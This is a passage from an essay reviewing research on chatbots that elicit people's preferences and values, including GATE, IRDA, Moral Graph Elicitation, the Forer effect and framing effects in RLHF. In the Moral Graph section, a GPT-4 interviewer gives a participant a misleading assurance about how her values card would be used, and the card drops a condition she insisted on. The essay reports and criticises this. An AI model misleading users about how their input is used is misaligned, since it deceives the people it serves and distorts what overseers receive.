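| Stealing bread | All three forms did significantly better | About level with written paragraphs |
| Email addresses | All three did better, but only invented cases significantly so | Better than written paragraphs |

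The result for articles is the most convincing. The result for email addresses is less so, because open questions were compared with written paragraphs that made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information at all. People can describe a rule wrongly even when they have no trouble applying it. One participant, for example, wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu".

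Stealing bread is the subject closest to what people usually mean by values, and the chatbot did no better on it than a paragraph written unaided. The same team's 2023 preprint gave a more favorable summary, counting improvements over written paragraphs in 7 of 10 comparisons on the time-based score, while the version published in 2025 reports a tie on moral reasoning. The groups were small, so the experiment might have missed a modest benefit. The subject was also narrow, and a person may be able to cover most of their views on a single act in a paragraph, so the tie doesn't tell us much about how interviews would do on a wider range of moral questions.

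Participants who wrote paragraphs about their preferences tended to overrate how well they had covered them. On a seven-point scale, their average rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for bread once they had seen the test cases. A user's feeling of having said everything is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot can stop asking.

Participants generally found the chatbot no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less. Yes-or-no questions and labelling were the easiest. Participants also reported that GATE's questions raised new considerations, more so in the bread and email address tasks than in the article task. It is unclear whether the questions helped participants think through their own views or gave them new ones, although Li and colleagues found no sign that the dialogue had changed verdicts on the test cases.

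All of the models are old, and the GPT-4 version dates from June 2023. When Li and colleagues gave the same transcripts to GPT-4o, open questions were still ahead on articles but fell behind on email addresses, apparently because GPT-4o took careless answers more literally. Today's models would probably ask better questions, but they would also learn more from a written paragraph, so the advantage of an interview might have grown or shrunk.

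### From general questions to particular ones

People seem to want different questions at different points in a conversation. Xia and colleagues showed 328 participants eight scenarios, ranging from a user with vague wishes to one who knew almost exactly what they wanted, and asked which reply they would prefer from the system. Participants mostly chose attribute questions in the early scenarios and item questions in the later ones. Only 21% thought attribute questions would be effective in every situation, and 25% thought item questions would be.

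In 47% of the turns that needed a question, annotators labelling the conversations about films preferred one that mixed the two kinds, such as asking whether someone wants another comedy like *Jojo Rabbit*. So a designer doesn't need to find the exact moment to switch between the two kinds.

The study shows which questions people like, but not how much a system learns from each. Xia and colleagues also built a recommender with separate components for eliciting preferences, recommending films and general chat. It put the right film in its top ten 31.4% of the time, compared with 27.4% for the best rival system, but a version without the separate components did so 33.5% of the time. The full version was better at identifying which of two replies annotators had preferred (60.4% against 52.5%). Treating elicitation as a separate skill may therefore make conversations more pleasant without making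 the recommendations more accurate.

Developers can also train a model to begin with general questions. Montazeralghaem and colleagues started with complete profiles of people's taste in films, which a language model had written from their past ratings. A model ordered the facts in each profile from general, such as favourite genres, to specific, such as a taste for silly humour, and wrote a question for each. The researchers then deleted the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific, until the profile was empty. They paired each incomplete profile with the question about the fact just deleted, and trained Gemma, a fairly small model from Google, to produce the question from the profile. In use, the model starts with an empty profile and asks first about genre and period, then about directors and tone, and finally about details such as special effects.

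The training worked well by its own measures. With up to ten questions, the trained model rebuilt profiles that shared much more wording with the originals. Its ROUGE score rose from 0.40 to 0.68 and its BLEU score from 0.28 to 0.49 (both measure shared wording on a scale from 0 to 1). The model gathered mostly broad information in the first five questions and turned to details around the sixth or seventh.

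However, the "user" was another language model with access to the finished profile. Boredom never affected its answers, and when the profile had nothing on a subject, its answer was recorded as "no preference". Many real people would give a non-attitude instead, so a model trained this way could learn to ask for uninformative details. Li and colleagues also tried simulated users in their GATE work. The simulations correctly predicted which methods would work better with people on articles and email addresses, but failed on moral questions. A team could reasonably use simulated users to weed out bad questions about films, but it should test questions about values on people.

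### Following up an answer

Suppose the woman with the news assistant says that she likes balanced reporting. The chatbot could follow up in at least four ways. It could ask what she was doing and thinking when she read something balanced, which particular article struck her as balanced, what she means by the word, or why balance matters to her.

Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*, compared these four kinds of follow-up, which they call descriptive, idiographic, clarifying and explanatory probes. Their chatbot, based on GPT-4o, interviewed 64 people about stress caused by technology. Each participant received only one kind of probe, in three conversations about their experiences, their requirements for new technology, and a phone feature that silences notifications. The researchers rated 1,287 replies for relevance, specificity and clarity.

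Asking for a particular instance worked best overall, and asking why generally worked worst. Replies to why-questions were less relevant, less specific and less clear than those about an instance, and they took more of people's time. In the first conversation, participants sent an average of about 12 messages when the chatbot asked why and about 8 when it asked for instances. In the last conversation, the averages were about 6 and 3. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the chatbot's repetitiveness at 6.3 when it asked why and 4.6 when it asked them to clarify.

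Those participants were asked why over and over, so this is good evidence against repeated asking, but weaker evidence against asking why once, after the user has given an example to explain. A clear, specific reply may still be unrepresentative if the article that comes to the woman's mind is just the last one she read. But an example helps with the worry about manufactured answers, because she read the article before the chatbot asked her anything, even if she may misremember why she liked it.

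With little guidance, chatbots may not follow up much on people's answers. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 428 turns by a voice chatbot that interviewed 15 university students about their use of AI. It ran on a 2025 version of GPT-4o, with a short outline and little other guidance. Only 21 turns (4.9%) asked for an example or more detail. Another 27.1% were bare acknowledgements, and one participant remarked that it often repeated phrases such as "wow, that's interesting". Participants who felt that the chatbot was listening pointed to moments when it restated what they had said, which it did in 7.0% of its turns.

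The chatbot was instructed to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of the turns that contained a question contained more than one. Participants frequently answered the first and forgot the rest. In a preference interview, a missing answer is easy to mistake for indifference. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking, before the chatbot asks each question, that it is a single question and builds on the last answer. They also suggest requiring at least two probes on important topics. The check would add to pauses that were already long enough to make some participants wonder whether the chatbot was still working. An extra second would probably bother people less in a typed conversation.

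Encouragement can also cause problems. After one student described how companies might use AI to train new employees, the chatbot praised the examples, which was harmless, but then added that AI could "definitely speed up learning processes", which the student had not said. If a chatbot told the woman that balanced reporting was essential in a democracy, she would find it harder to admit that she mostly enjoys columnists she agrees with. The chatbot can thank her for a detailed answer without agreeing with it.

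### When to stop

The GATE methods led more clearly on the score that gave credit for speed than on predictions made at the end of the five minutes. Li and colleagues infer that the gains come early and then level off, and that further questions may not be worthwhile. That applies to questions about what to read, where most of the useful facts are simple, but need not apply to questions about a person's views on end-of-life care.

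Jacobsen and colleagues set no fixed end to their conversations and asked participants to type "goodbye" when they had nothing more to share. Fifteen of the 64 participants complained that the chatbot became repetitive, and a couple found it hard to know when to stop. In one of Zhang and colleagues' sessions, the chatbot ended the interview while the participant was still engaged. A chatbot can avoid both problems by giving the expected length at the start and letting the user decide at the end whether to go on.

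A chatbot also needs to leave a topic at the right time. Li and colleagues tried Mixtral, an openly available model, as an interviewer. One user mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction in their first answer, and the model asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the user finally asked to talk about running, the model replied by asking whether they had read about running as a way to build resilience in post-apocalyptic scenarios. This happened even though the prompt instructed the model to cover a broad range of topics, so a designer would do better to have ordinary software count the questions on each topic and force a change after three or four.

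The rule from *Ask, Relax, or Act?* also suggests that the assistant should stop asking questions once no further answer would change what it does next. For a news feed, this point comes sooner than it might seem, because the assistant can ask again later.

### Planning five minutes

A plan for the woman's interview might look like this. Nobody has tested this exact sequence, and the times are estimates.

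| Stage | What the chatbot does | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Drops questions whose answers would not change the feed | None |
| Opening | Asks one open question about what she wants from the news | About a minute of typing, and the most thought |
| Follow-up | Asks for a recent story she was glad to have read, and then once why | About a minute, and some effort to remember |
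| Cases | Shows six invented headlines near the limits of what she has said, with "no view" as a possible answer | About ten seconds each |
| Close | Tells her that it has enough to start, and offers to continue | One click |

That leaves about two minutes for her to correct the record. The invented headlines come late because the chatbot needs her earlier answers to find the difficult cases. If she has said she wants court reports but no gossip, it can show her a headline about a judge's affair. She may want to explain her choice, so each headline should have a box for a few words as well as the buttons.

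The assistant can leave its other questions for later. When it doesn't know how to handle a real story, it can show her the story and ask, which takes a few seconds and saves her from imagining the case in advance. It should do this sparingly, perhaps once or twice a week, or she will start clicking anything to dismiss the question. A chatbot taking instructions about medical treatment can't rely on asking later, so it should go through many more cases at the start, even if that takes an hour.

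## Asking for reasons: dialogues designed to make users reflect

An interview of a few minutes mostly collects what people can already say about themselves. Someone who has never thought about what she wants from the news may need something to react to first. Some designers have therefore built chatbots that ask for reasons, suggest considerations the user hasn't mentioned, and let her revise her answer. But a suggestion may also give her an idea she didn't have before.

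### Defining "respectful" with a chatbot

Blair and colleagues built Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA), a system designed to learn what one person means by a word such as "respectful" and then judge new cases as that person would. In their first study, the cases were short clips from a simple computer game. Four characters share a grid of 36 squares, and each owns an orchard covering a quarter of it. The blue character earns points for picking apples but nothing for collecting rubbish. The user watches the clips and decides whether the blue character treats its neighbours with respect.

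*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier and longer account, describes how the software sorts more than 1,000 clips into groups of similar ones and picks the most typical from each group, so that a handful covers a wide range of behaviour. For each chosen clip, the user explains in one to three sentences whether the character is being respectful.

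A language model then reads her explanations, along with text versions of the clips, and guesses what she is basing her judgments on. In a simplified example, the chatbot tells the user that she seems to care whether the character stays in its own orchard. It adds that she could also consider whether the character helps to pick up rubbish and whether it steals apples. She says whether the guess is right and whether the other considerations matter. If this changes her mind, she can explain the same clips again.

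Once she is happy with her definition, the system looks for clips that it still can't classify. For each clip, the language model gives a probability p that she would call it respectful and a probability q that she would call it disrespectful. Its uncertainty is

U = 1 − |p − q|.

U is 0.02 if the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.90 if they are 0.55 and 0.45. The system asks her about the clip with the highest U, adds her explanation to the record, and repeats this until U is below a set limit for every clip. The language model can then act as the predictor. It reads the whole conversation and a new clip, then gives the label to which it assigns the higher probability.

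The news assistant could work the same way. Suppose the woman turns down four stories out of six and the chatbot guesses that she dislikes crime stories. She might reply that she doesn't mind them, but doesn't want to read about suspects who haven't been charged. She might not have thought of that rule if the chatbot had simply asked for her views on crime reporting.

### How well the predictions did

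Twenty-one people from the University of Waterloo used IRDA to define respect. Another nine used it to explain what a self-driving car should do when it must hit one group of people or another. To save time, the researchers limited each person to one revision and one round of uncertain cases. The dialogue averaged about 16 minutes in the respect study and 18 and a half in the car study. Everyone then labelled 50 cases, and the researchers scored the predictors on 20 of them.

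They used balanced accuracy for respect, averaging the success rate on cases a person called respectful with the success rate on cases that person called disrespectful. A predictor that always gives the more common answer scores 50% on this measure, however unevenly the cases are split. They used ordinary accuracy for the car dilemmas.

| Predictor | Respect (21 people) | Car dilemmas (9 people) |
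|---|---|---|
| IRDA | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without the reflective exchange | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| The same network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The reflective exchange added 9 points for respect (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and 12 points for the car dilemmas (4 to 27). The car result is weaker because so few people took part. A predictor with 65% accuracy gets about one decision in three wrong, which is a lot for a system meant to act on someone's behalf.

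Participants disagreed a good deal about respect. From the conversations, the researchers identified 12 considerations that participants used, such as whether the character entered an orchard while its owner was away. One participant considered only whether the character stayed in its own orchard, three used seven considerations each, and just one pair used the same set. This explains why the network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance, even with 630 labels. Participants agreed more about the car dilemmas. Eight of the nine wanted to minimise deaths and eight cared whether pedestrians were obeying the traffic rules, so pooling their answers worked well.

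The 79% is a problem for IRDA because labelling the car dilemmas took less time than the dialogue and gave a much better predictor. At the speed people labelled them, 30 labels would take about 7 minutes, less than half the length of the dialogue. However, the researchers had made the network's task easier by turning each dilemma into 26 numbers, such as how many children each group contained. A different network, given pictures of the dilemmas instead, scored 67% with the same number of labels. In the respect study, 30 labels would take about 8 minutes, but the dialogue gave the better predictor.

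Blair and colleagues conclude that reflective dialogue is most useful when people differ widely and each can judge only a few examples. This seems right for the old versions of GPT they used, although the studies didn't test a language model with 30 labels.

### Where the definition came from

Everyone in these studies labelled the test cases after the dialogue. According to the 2024 account, nobody used the comparison system on its own. The researchers built its predictor from what the same people had said about the clips before the chatbot offered its guess and suggestions, then scored both predictors against the labels people gave after the dialogue.

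Suppose a user at first judges the blue character only by whether it stays in its own orchard. The chatbot mentions rubbish, and she agrees that it matters. Later she sees the character tidy up a neighbour's orchard and labels this respectful. IRDA's predictor has her remark about rubbish and predicts the label correctly, while the comparison predictor has only her old rule and gets it wrong. The predictors' scores would be the same whether she had always cared about rubbish or had just picked up the idea from the chatbot.

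Some participants changed their definitions. In interviews afterwards, at least five said that the chatbot's suggestions had made them reconsider. The suggestions helped two of them narrow down what they were considering, and led two others to think about respect in ways that hadn't occurred to them. Another participant heard the suggestions but kept their original view. The clips also led several people to expand their definitions, by showing behaviour that the original definitions didn't fit.

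Blair and colleagues describe this as a process of discovering and refining values, and they use the car study to answer the suspicion that the chatbot simply supplied those values. People's opinions in that study were more fixed, and only one of the nine chose to go back and revise, yet reflection still improved the predictions. So reflection must also help people communicate views they already hold. This is plausible because even someone with a firm rule will probably state it more fully after hearing a slightly wrong version of it.

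The evidence for this reply is thin, though, because it rests on nine people, all of whom read the suggestions whether or not they went back to the earlier cases. One said that new factors came to seem necessary as more dilemmas came up. IRDA's predictor also had more text than the comparison predictor, so some of the gain may have come from people saying more, whether or not they reflected. To check this, researchers could have some users spend the same time explaining extra clips, with no suggestions from the chatbot. To find out whether the dialogue changed people's labels, they would need a group that labelled the cases without any dialogue.

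Even if the chatbot introduced the idea of rubbish, the user's new definition might still be a considered value, since people often learn what they care about from other people's remarks. But a language model determines which alternatives the user hears. Some participants thought it respectful for the character to enter a neighbour's orchard if that neighbour had entered the character's orchard first. A user who would have agreed might end up with a different definition, and be just as satisfied with it, if the chatbot mentioned only rubbish and stolen apples.

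Designers could reduce this problem by drawing the suggestions at random from everything earlier users had raised, rather than letting the model choose them. They could also record what the user said unprompted separately from what she agreed to after a suggestion. The predictor could then rely less on the suggested reasons, and anyone checking the system later could see how much of her definition came from the chatbot.

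### From a slogan to a values card

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* proposes Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE), which begins with a person's opinion and works back to a choice they have made, whereas IRDA begins with cases and works towards reasons. Unlike IRDA, MGE is meant to collect values from many people and combine them into guidance for a model that serves everyone.

Participants chose one of three messages that someone might send to ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. The third asks what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on January 6. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. Most people answer such questions with rules, goals or slogans, so the chatbot had four ways to elicit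 more than that.

| Strategy | When the chatbot uses it | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Similar choices | Usually at the start | What do you pay attention to when you choose by this value? |
| Underlying good | After a slogan or a rule | What good thing is the rule there to make possible? |
| The user's history | When the user can't answer | When did you live by this value, and what did you pay attention to then? |
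| Role models | When no personal story comes to mind | Whom do you admire for this, and what would they pay attention to? |

In line with Taylor's account of values, the chatbot next checks that the things the user pays attention to are not just means to an end. Another prompt lists them on a values card, with a title and a one-sentence summary. The user can ask for changes until she is satisfied.

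Klingefjord and colleagues print one conversation in full. The participant, a Christian woman, had chosen the question about abortion. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that an abortion would be murder. The chatbot asked about a decision she had based on these values, and she replied with a commandment. When it asked again, she recalled thinking she was pregnant in college, when she was mostly concerned about herself and would have had an abortion. She remembered how scared she had been, and said that she hadn't fully considered the outcome and now tries to think of how others would feel.

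Asking about her history worked very well up to this point. In a few minutes, she went from giving a slogan to describing an experience that had changed her mind. The interview went less well after she mentioned the Bible. The chatbot asked whether consulting it made her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She said yes to both in almost the same words, so her answers added very little information.

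The card GPT-4 wrote for her was titled "Religious Adherence" and instructed ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. Its list included feelings of "loyalty and blessing", neither of which she had mentioned. The card left out her fear and her concern for other people's feelings, the most personal things she had said.

She approved the card on the condition that it apply only to Christians. She explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their religion would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users and asked whether she was satisfied, and she said no. The chatbot then asked her to think only about her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she agreed to the card, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, and the transcript shows no revised card.

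The chatbot's assurance was misleading at best. The chatbot had opened by asking how ChatGPT should respond to other people, and her value went into a collection designed to shape a model for the public. Klingefjord and colleagues regard the card as a substantial reduction in ideology, and in a sense it is, because a Muslim could accept it as easily as a Christian. But that is what she objected to. The process made her value easier for others to accept by dropping a condition she had stated three times.

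In the trial, 97% of participants reached a card, including people who began with slogans like hers. That is a good completion rate for a demanding task, but it doesn't measure how many cards left out something the person had insisted on.

### Voting on which values are wiser

Cards from different people can conflict, so MGE also has participants judge which values are wiser. GPT-4 picks pairs of cards that might be related and, for each pair, writes a short story about someone who moves from one value to the other. Each participant reads three of these stories and decides whether the person in each became wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. If a majority says yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one and note the context, such as advising someone in distress. They call the result a moral graph.

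PageRank, a method originally designed to rank web pages by the links between them, determines the winning values in each context. If people judge value A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, both judgements raise D's rank. A value that few people start with can therefore win if a chain of such judgements leads to it from more popular values.

On the abortion question, participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion most often produced a card called "Informed Autonomy". The card rose in the PageRank order as more people's judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The researchers see this as a sign that the graph can bring out expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance. However, this is only one card, and it came from about 13 of the 60 relevant conversations.

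The trial involved 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and politics. It took them a median of 15 minutes and produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented by the process. People whose first message GPT-4 rated as ideological felt no less well represented than the others.

The researchers also showed participants where their own card had ended up, next to one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise. Asked whether their card's position was fair, 89% said yes. Elsewhere in the paper, Klingefjord and colleagues cite this figure to say that people endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, but people can accept the result of a fair vote without agreeing with it.

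Another test examined whether values transfer between situations. Participants saw six cards, some from the question they had chosen and some from the other two, and picked the ones they thought would be wise to apply to their question. They picked cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and cards from the other questions 38.3% of the time. This fits the researchers' view that the cards capture something more general than an opinion about abortion or homework, but it would also fit if the cards were vague enough to suit almost any situation. The software also contributed to the result by choosing cards that resembled the participant's own.

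The stories are the part of MGE most open to criticism. GPT-4 writes each one by first working out what both values are really about, then what the move from one to the other clarified. In the published example, the narrator sticks to routines and feels exhausted. A chat with a friend about astronomy then leads to hours of happy research, and the narrator realises that curiosity can achieve more than discipline. Few readers would deny that the narrator has learned something, but it would be easy to write the opposite story, in which someone follows her curiosity through five unfinished hobbies until a music teacher gets her to practise every day.

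Klingefjord and colleagues say they designed the stories to suggest a gain in wisdom so that participants would judge which value was "wiser" in the researchers' sense, and not just vote for the one they liked. They concede that this introduces the model's biases, and that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. They suggest that future stories could be based on changes users have described in their own conversations.

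They can also point out that participants did not approve everything. For example, people didn't judge either curiosity or a healthy family environment to be wiser than the other. The arrows also formed only one small loop, in which following them led back to the starting value. That is evidence against careless voting, but weaker evidence against model bias. GPT-4 both chose the pairs and wrote the stories, and if it consistently favoured gentle values over strict ones, the arrows would fit together for that reason.

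A simple check, like the one for the retired teacher, would be to write each story in both directions and show the two versions to different people. If most readers of each version approved of the move, the arrow would mainly show that GPT-4 can write a persuasive story.

### What it proves that people recognise themselves

Much of the evidence for MGE is that people recognise the results as their own. In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 of his students a personality test, and a week later he handed each of them a description supposedly based on their answers. Every student received the same description, which Forer had put together from an astrology book and which included the line "Security is one of your major goals in life." On average, they rated its accuracy at 4.30 on a scale from 0 to 5.

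The Forer effect is people's tendency to accept flattering, general descriptions as specially true of themselves. Later studies found that it is stronger when people believe the description was written just for them, when they trust its author, and when it is mostly positive. Most of Forer's lines are true of most people, so his students weren't exactly mistaken, but their high ratings were no evidence that he had learned anything about them individually.

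A values card meets all of these conditions. It follows a friendly conversation about the user's own life, it describes something she cherishes, and its phrases are often general. MGE also has a step that resembles Forer's experiment. When a new card seems to express the same value as an existing one, the software shows the user the existing card instead. Later, 95% of participants said the card they ended up with after this merging represented them well. The researchers take this to mean that the merging worked, and perhaps it did, but it also means that people were quite willing to recognise themselves in cards the system had written for somebody else.

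How much this matters depends on what the card is for. A card that fits half the country is useful for guiding a public model because it records something many people share, but it is nearly useless to an assistant choosing news stories for one woman because it barely distinguishes her from other people.

Klingefjord and colleagues have some evidence that people won't approve just anything. They ran two comparison exercises, each with 300 Americans, who voted on short statements by others about how a chatbot should behave. These voters gave lower ratings than the MGE participants on every question about the legitimacy of the process. But none of them received a personal summary, and the Forer effect comes from reading one.

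A better test would include some descriptions that people should reject. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, ran such a test with 20 people, mostly in their early twenties, recruited through personal and professional contacts. For about a month, the participants messaged Day, a chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Day had instructions to behave like a curious friend, with no mention of values. Afterwards, a model tried to answer five questions as each participant would. One question was about wealth and another was about community versus individual freedom. The participants had written the other three themselves, as questions they would use to vet a potential friend.

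For every question, participants rated four answers from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), without knowing where each came from. The researchers converted the average ratings to a scale on which 1 becomes 0% and 6 becomes 100%.

| What the model based its answer on | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The participant's chats with Day | 77% |
| The participant's answers to a questionnaire about values | 73% |
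| Random values | 51% |
| The opposite of the participant's views | 35% |

These percentages are levels of resemblance, not the share of answers that were right. The 51% for random values is the most useful figure for judging the Forer effect, because it is roughly the approval a plausible answer gets when it has nothing to do with the person. Participants sometimes gave these answers middling ratings for being "nice" or general enough to fit anybody. Answers based on chats scored 26 points higher, so participants were recognising something specific to themselves.

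Part of what participants recognised was probably their own way of talking, since the ratings covered both what an answer said and how it said it, and the model had a month of each person's messages to imitate. The questionnaire answers are better evidence that participants recognised more than their own style. For those, the model had only 19 numbers, one for each value, and still did 22 points better than with random values. But the numbers came from what participants had said about themselves. The result shows that people can recognise their own self-description when a model puts it into words, but it doesn't show whether that description was right.

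In another part of the study, a model filled in the 57-item questionnaire for each participant, using only the chats. On average across the 19 values, 63.6% of its scores were within one point of the participant's own on the six-point scale, compared with about 44% for two scores picked at random. The researchers then showed participants two charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one based on the model's, again without saying which was which. Fifteen of the 20 preferred the chart based on their own answers. Despite these modest results, 13 participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

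### When an explanation changes the answer

Yun and colleagues also let participants read the model's reason for every score. One man had rated the importance of living in a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model's score was 2, because he had never brought the subject up with Day. The written reason, phrased in his voice, was that he didn't really think about it. After reading it, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

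The researchers regard this as automation bias, meaning too much trust in what a machine produces. The model had no evidence about his view, since national security hadn't come up in a month of casual conversation. People rarely tell a friend that they are glad to live in a stable country. He may also have given the questionnaire a respectable answer without much thought, and the explanation may have made him more honest. He remarked that the model might have picked up what he really believed, as opposed to what he wanted. His agreement fits either account, so we can't tell from it which of his two answers was the considered one.

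Other participants resisted. The model gave one man 5 out of 6 for wanting power over people, partly because he enjoyed provoking reactions from the chatbot. He insisted he was only curious and kept his own score of 2. Another laughed when the model cited his cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he didn't care about wealth. Both had specific evidence to dispute, while the man who changed his mind about national security had only a smooth explanation for why there was none.

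Some explanations helped participants notice that they had misread the questionnaire. This happened to two people, and one woman said she would have answered as the model did once she understood the question. Designers therefore have reason to keep explanations but make them easier to dispute. Yun and colleagues suggest showing the messages behind each conclusion, how uncertain the model is, and the best reason for thinking the opposite. They caution that their results concern perceived alignment, which is how well people feel a model represents them, and that persuasive explanations may have increased it.

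Anyone running a reflective interview could borrow their decoys. After the conversation, the system could show the user her own card and two it wrote for other people on the same subject, and ask which fits her best. If users pick a stranger's card about as often as their own, their approval is little evidence that the interview worked. The system should do this before it explains anything, so that users judge the card and not the argument for it. It should also ask what is wrong or missing, and add the reply to the card. The Christian participant would then have had a card that applied only to Christians, and whoever built the public model would have had to decide openly whether to follow it.

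## How the wording and order of questions change the answers

The wording of a chatbot's question can change what a user says, even if the question suggests nothing new to her. If the chatbot asks the woman with the news assistant whether she is tired of sensational crime stories, she will probably say yes. If it asks whether she wants to hear about crimes near her home, she may well say yes again. Both answers could be sincere, but her feed would depend on which question the chatbot asked.

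Psychologists call it a framing effect when wording or presentation changes people's answers while the substance stays the same. This is hard to isolate in conversation, because rewording a question often adds a fact or asks something slightly different. Someone who gives different answers to two different questions isn't being inconsistent, but a system that records both answers simply as "preferences" will still misrepresent her preferences.

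### Eight ways to push an answer

| Route | A version that pushes | A fairer version |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded wording | "Shall I protect you from sensational crime stories?" | "Would you like more crime reporting, less, or about the same?" |
| Presupposition | "What annoys you most about opinion columns?" | "What do you think of opinion columns, if you read them?" |
| Set of options | "Do you prefer politics or business?" | The same question, with "both", "neither" and "something else" |
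| Order | "Long analysis or short updates?", in that order for every user | The same question, with the order chosen at random |
| Default | "Your feed is 60% national news. Shall I keep it that way?" | "How much of your feed should be national news, if you mind at all?" |
| Agreement | "Great, it's so important to follow world events! Which regions?" | "Thanks. Would you like more foreign news than you get now?" |
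| Earlier turns | Three questions about fake news, then "How much do reliable sources matter to you?" | The question about sources first, before any mention of fake news |
| Summary | "You are passionate about global journalism." | "You said you would read foreign news if it affected prices here." |

A printed questionnaire can have most of these faults too, but it can't congratulate users on their answers or summarize a hesitant answer as a confident one. It also gives everyone the same questions, so a careful reader can find the faults before anyone fills it in. A chatbot that writes its own questions may word one well for the first user and badly for the next, and the team will only find out by reading transcripts.

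### Changing the question on purpose

An algorithm that learns from people's comparisons relies on an assumption about how people choose. If that assumption is wrong, the algorithm learns the wrong preferences. Researchers usually try to improve the assumption, but in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people choose to fit the assumption.

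In one experiment, participants watched a van drive around a grid. The van lost 1 point for each move, gained 1 for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the destination. Participants learned the scoring first, so they were all supposed to care about the same things. They then compared pairs of short paths that began on the same square.

There are two sensible ways to judge such a path. Its partial return is the number of points the van earns along the way. Its regret is the number of points the van has thrown away, compared with perfect play:

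regret = best score possible from the start − (points earned on the path + best score possible from its end).

Suppose the destination is five moves away, so the best possible score is 50 − 5 = 45. Path A takes three moves, collects a coin and ends six moves from the destination. Path B takes three moves towards the destination and ends two moves from it.

| | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
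| Path A | −3 + 1 = −2 | 45 − (−2 + 44) = 3 |
| Path B | −3 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 |

A is better by 1 point on partial return, but B is better by 3 points on regret. The preference models used in RLHF convert an advantage of x points for A into a probability of choosing A, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). If we use these points directly as x, the predicted probability of choosing A is 73% under the partial return model and about 5% under the regret model.

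The researchers tried three ways to make people follow one model or the other: displaying the relevant numbers next to each path, training people to calculate and use those numbers, and changing only the question. In the third experiment, the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Other participants saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which should favour partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which should favour regret. The table gives the share of choices that agreed with each model, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers were trying to influence.

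| What the researchers changed | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the numbers (about 40 people per group) | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Trained people to use them (10 per group) | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Trained people in one game and tested them in another (10 per group) | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed only the question (9 per group) | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

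Asking about immediate outcomes changed agreement with partial return by about 10 points, while asking about decision-making had no effect on agreement with regret. The result for partial return is statistically significant, but the test treats several hundred choices as independent, although they came from nine people in each group. The true effect could therefore be much smaller or larger.

The researchers had voted among themselves on which wordings would work best, but one wording still surprised them. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, they asked some people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to steer their answers towards a third model, based on how well things had turned out, luck included. The question had no significant effect in that direction, but it significantly improved the fit to the regret model. If experts can't predict which way their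 own wording will push people in a simple game, a team writing questions about people's values shouldn't rely on reading them through to judge whether they're fair.

I would hesitate to call the 10 points a framing effect, because a path can have the better immediate outcome and still be the worse decision, so the two questions can have different correct answers. This makes the finding more useful to an interviewer, since "Which headline would you click on?" and "Which story would you be glad to have read?" also have different correct answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer and keeping them separate. In their lottery example, partial return records that winning is better than losing, and regret records that buying the ticket was a mistake.

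The training experiment is more troubling. People trained to choose by partial return followed that rule in three-quarters of their choices, but afterwards they rated how often they agreed with it at only 4.2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). People trained on regret rated their rule at 6.3. The training also made people less likely to say that they couldn't decide. In 500 comparisons per group, the control group answered "can't tell" 27 times, the regret group 9 times, and the partial-return group 3 times. The partial-return group would therefore have looked the most certain to anyone who saw only the comparison data, even though they agreed with their rule less often than the regret group did.

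The researchers say they changed how people expressed their preferences but not the preferences themselves. That is plausible in this game because everybody had learned what a coin was worth. Nobody has taught the woman what a court report is worth to her, so if her answers change, her designer can't check whether her values changed too.

### Defaults and demanding conversations

People tend to keep whatever is already in place, which is known as status quo bias. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), a chatbot presented three classic choices to 1,100 people. One was how to divide a safety budget between cars and roads. When the chatbot mentioned no current split, 23% chose to spend 60% on cars and 40% on roads. The share was 51% when the chatbot said that this was the current split, and 14% when it said that the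 current split was even.

They also tested whether a tiring conversation makes the bias worse. Before the choice, half of the participants answered easy questions, such as whether they liked pop music. The others had to compare four musicians in their heads. For example, the second played twice as many shows as the first, and the third earned half as much as the first. They also had to remember the details of the fourth. This group found the conversation much more demanding, but that made little difference to the bias.

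| Option | Chosen when the alternative was in place → when it was in place itself, after easy questions | The same, after demanding questions |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 budget | 14% → 51% | 16% → 47% |
| Job at a prestigious college | 53% → 70% | 57% → 71% |

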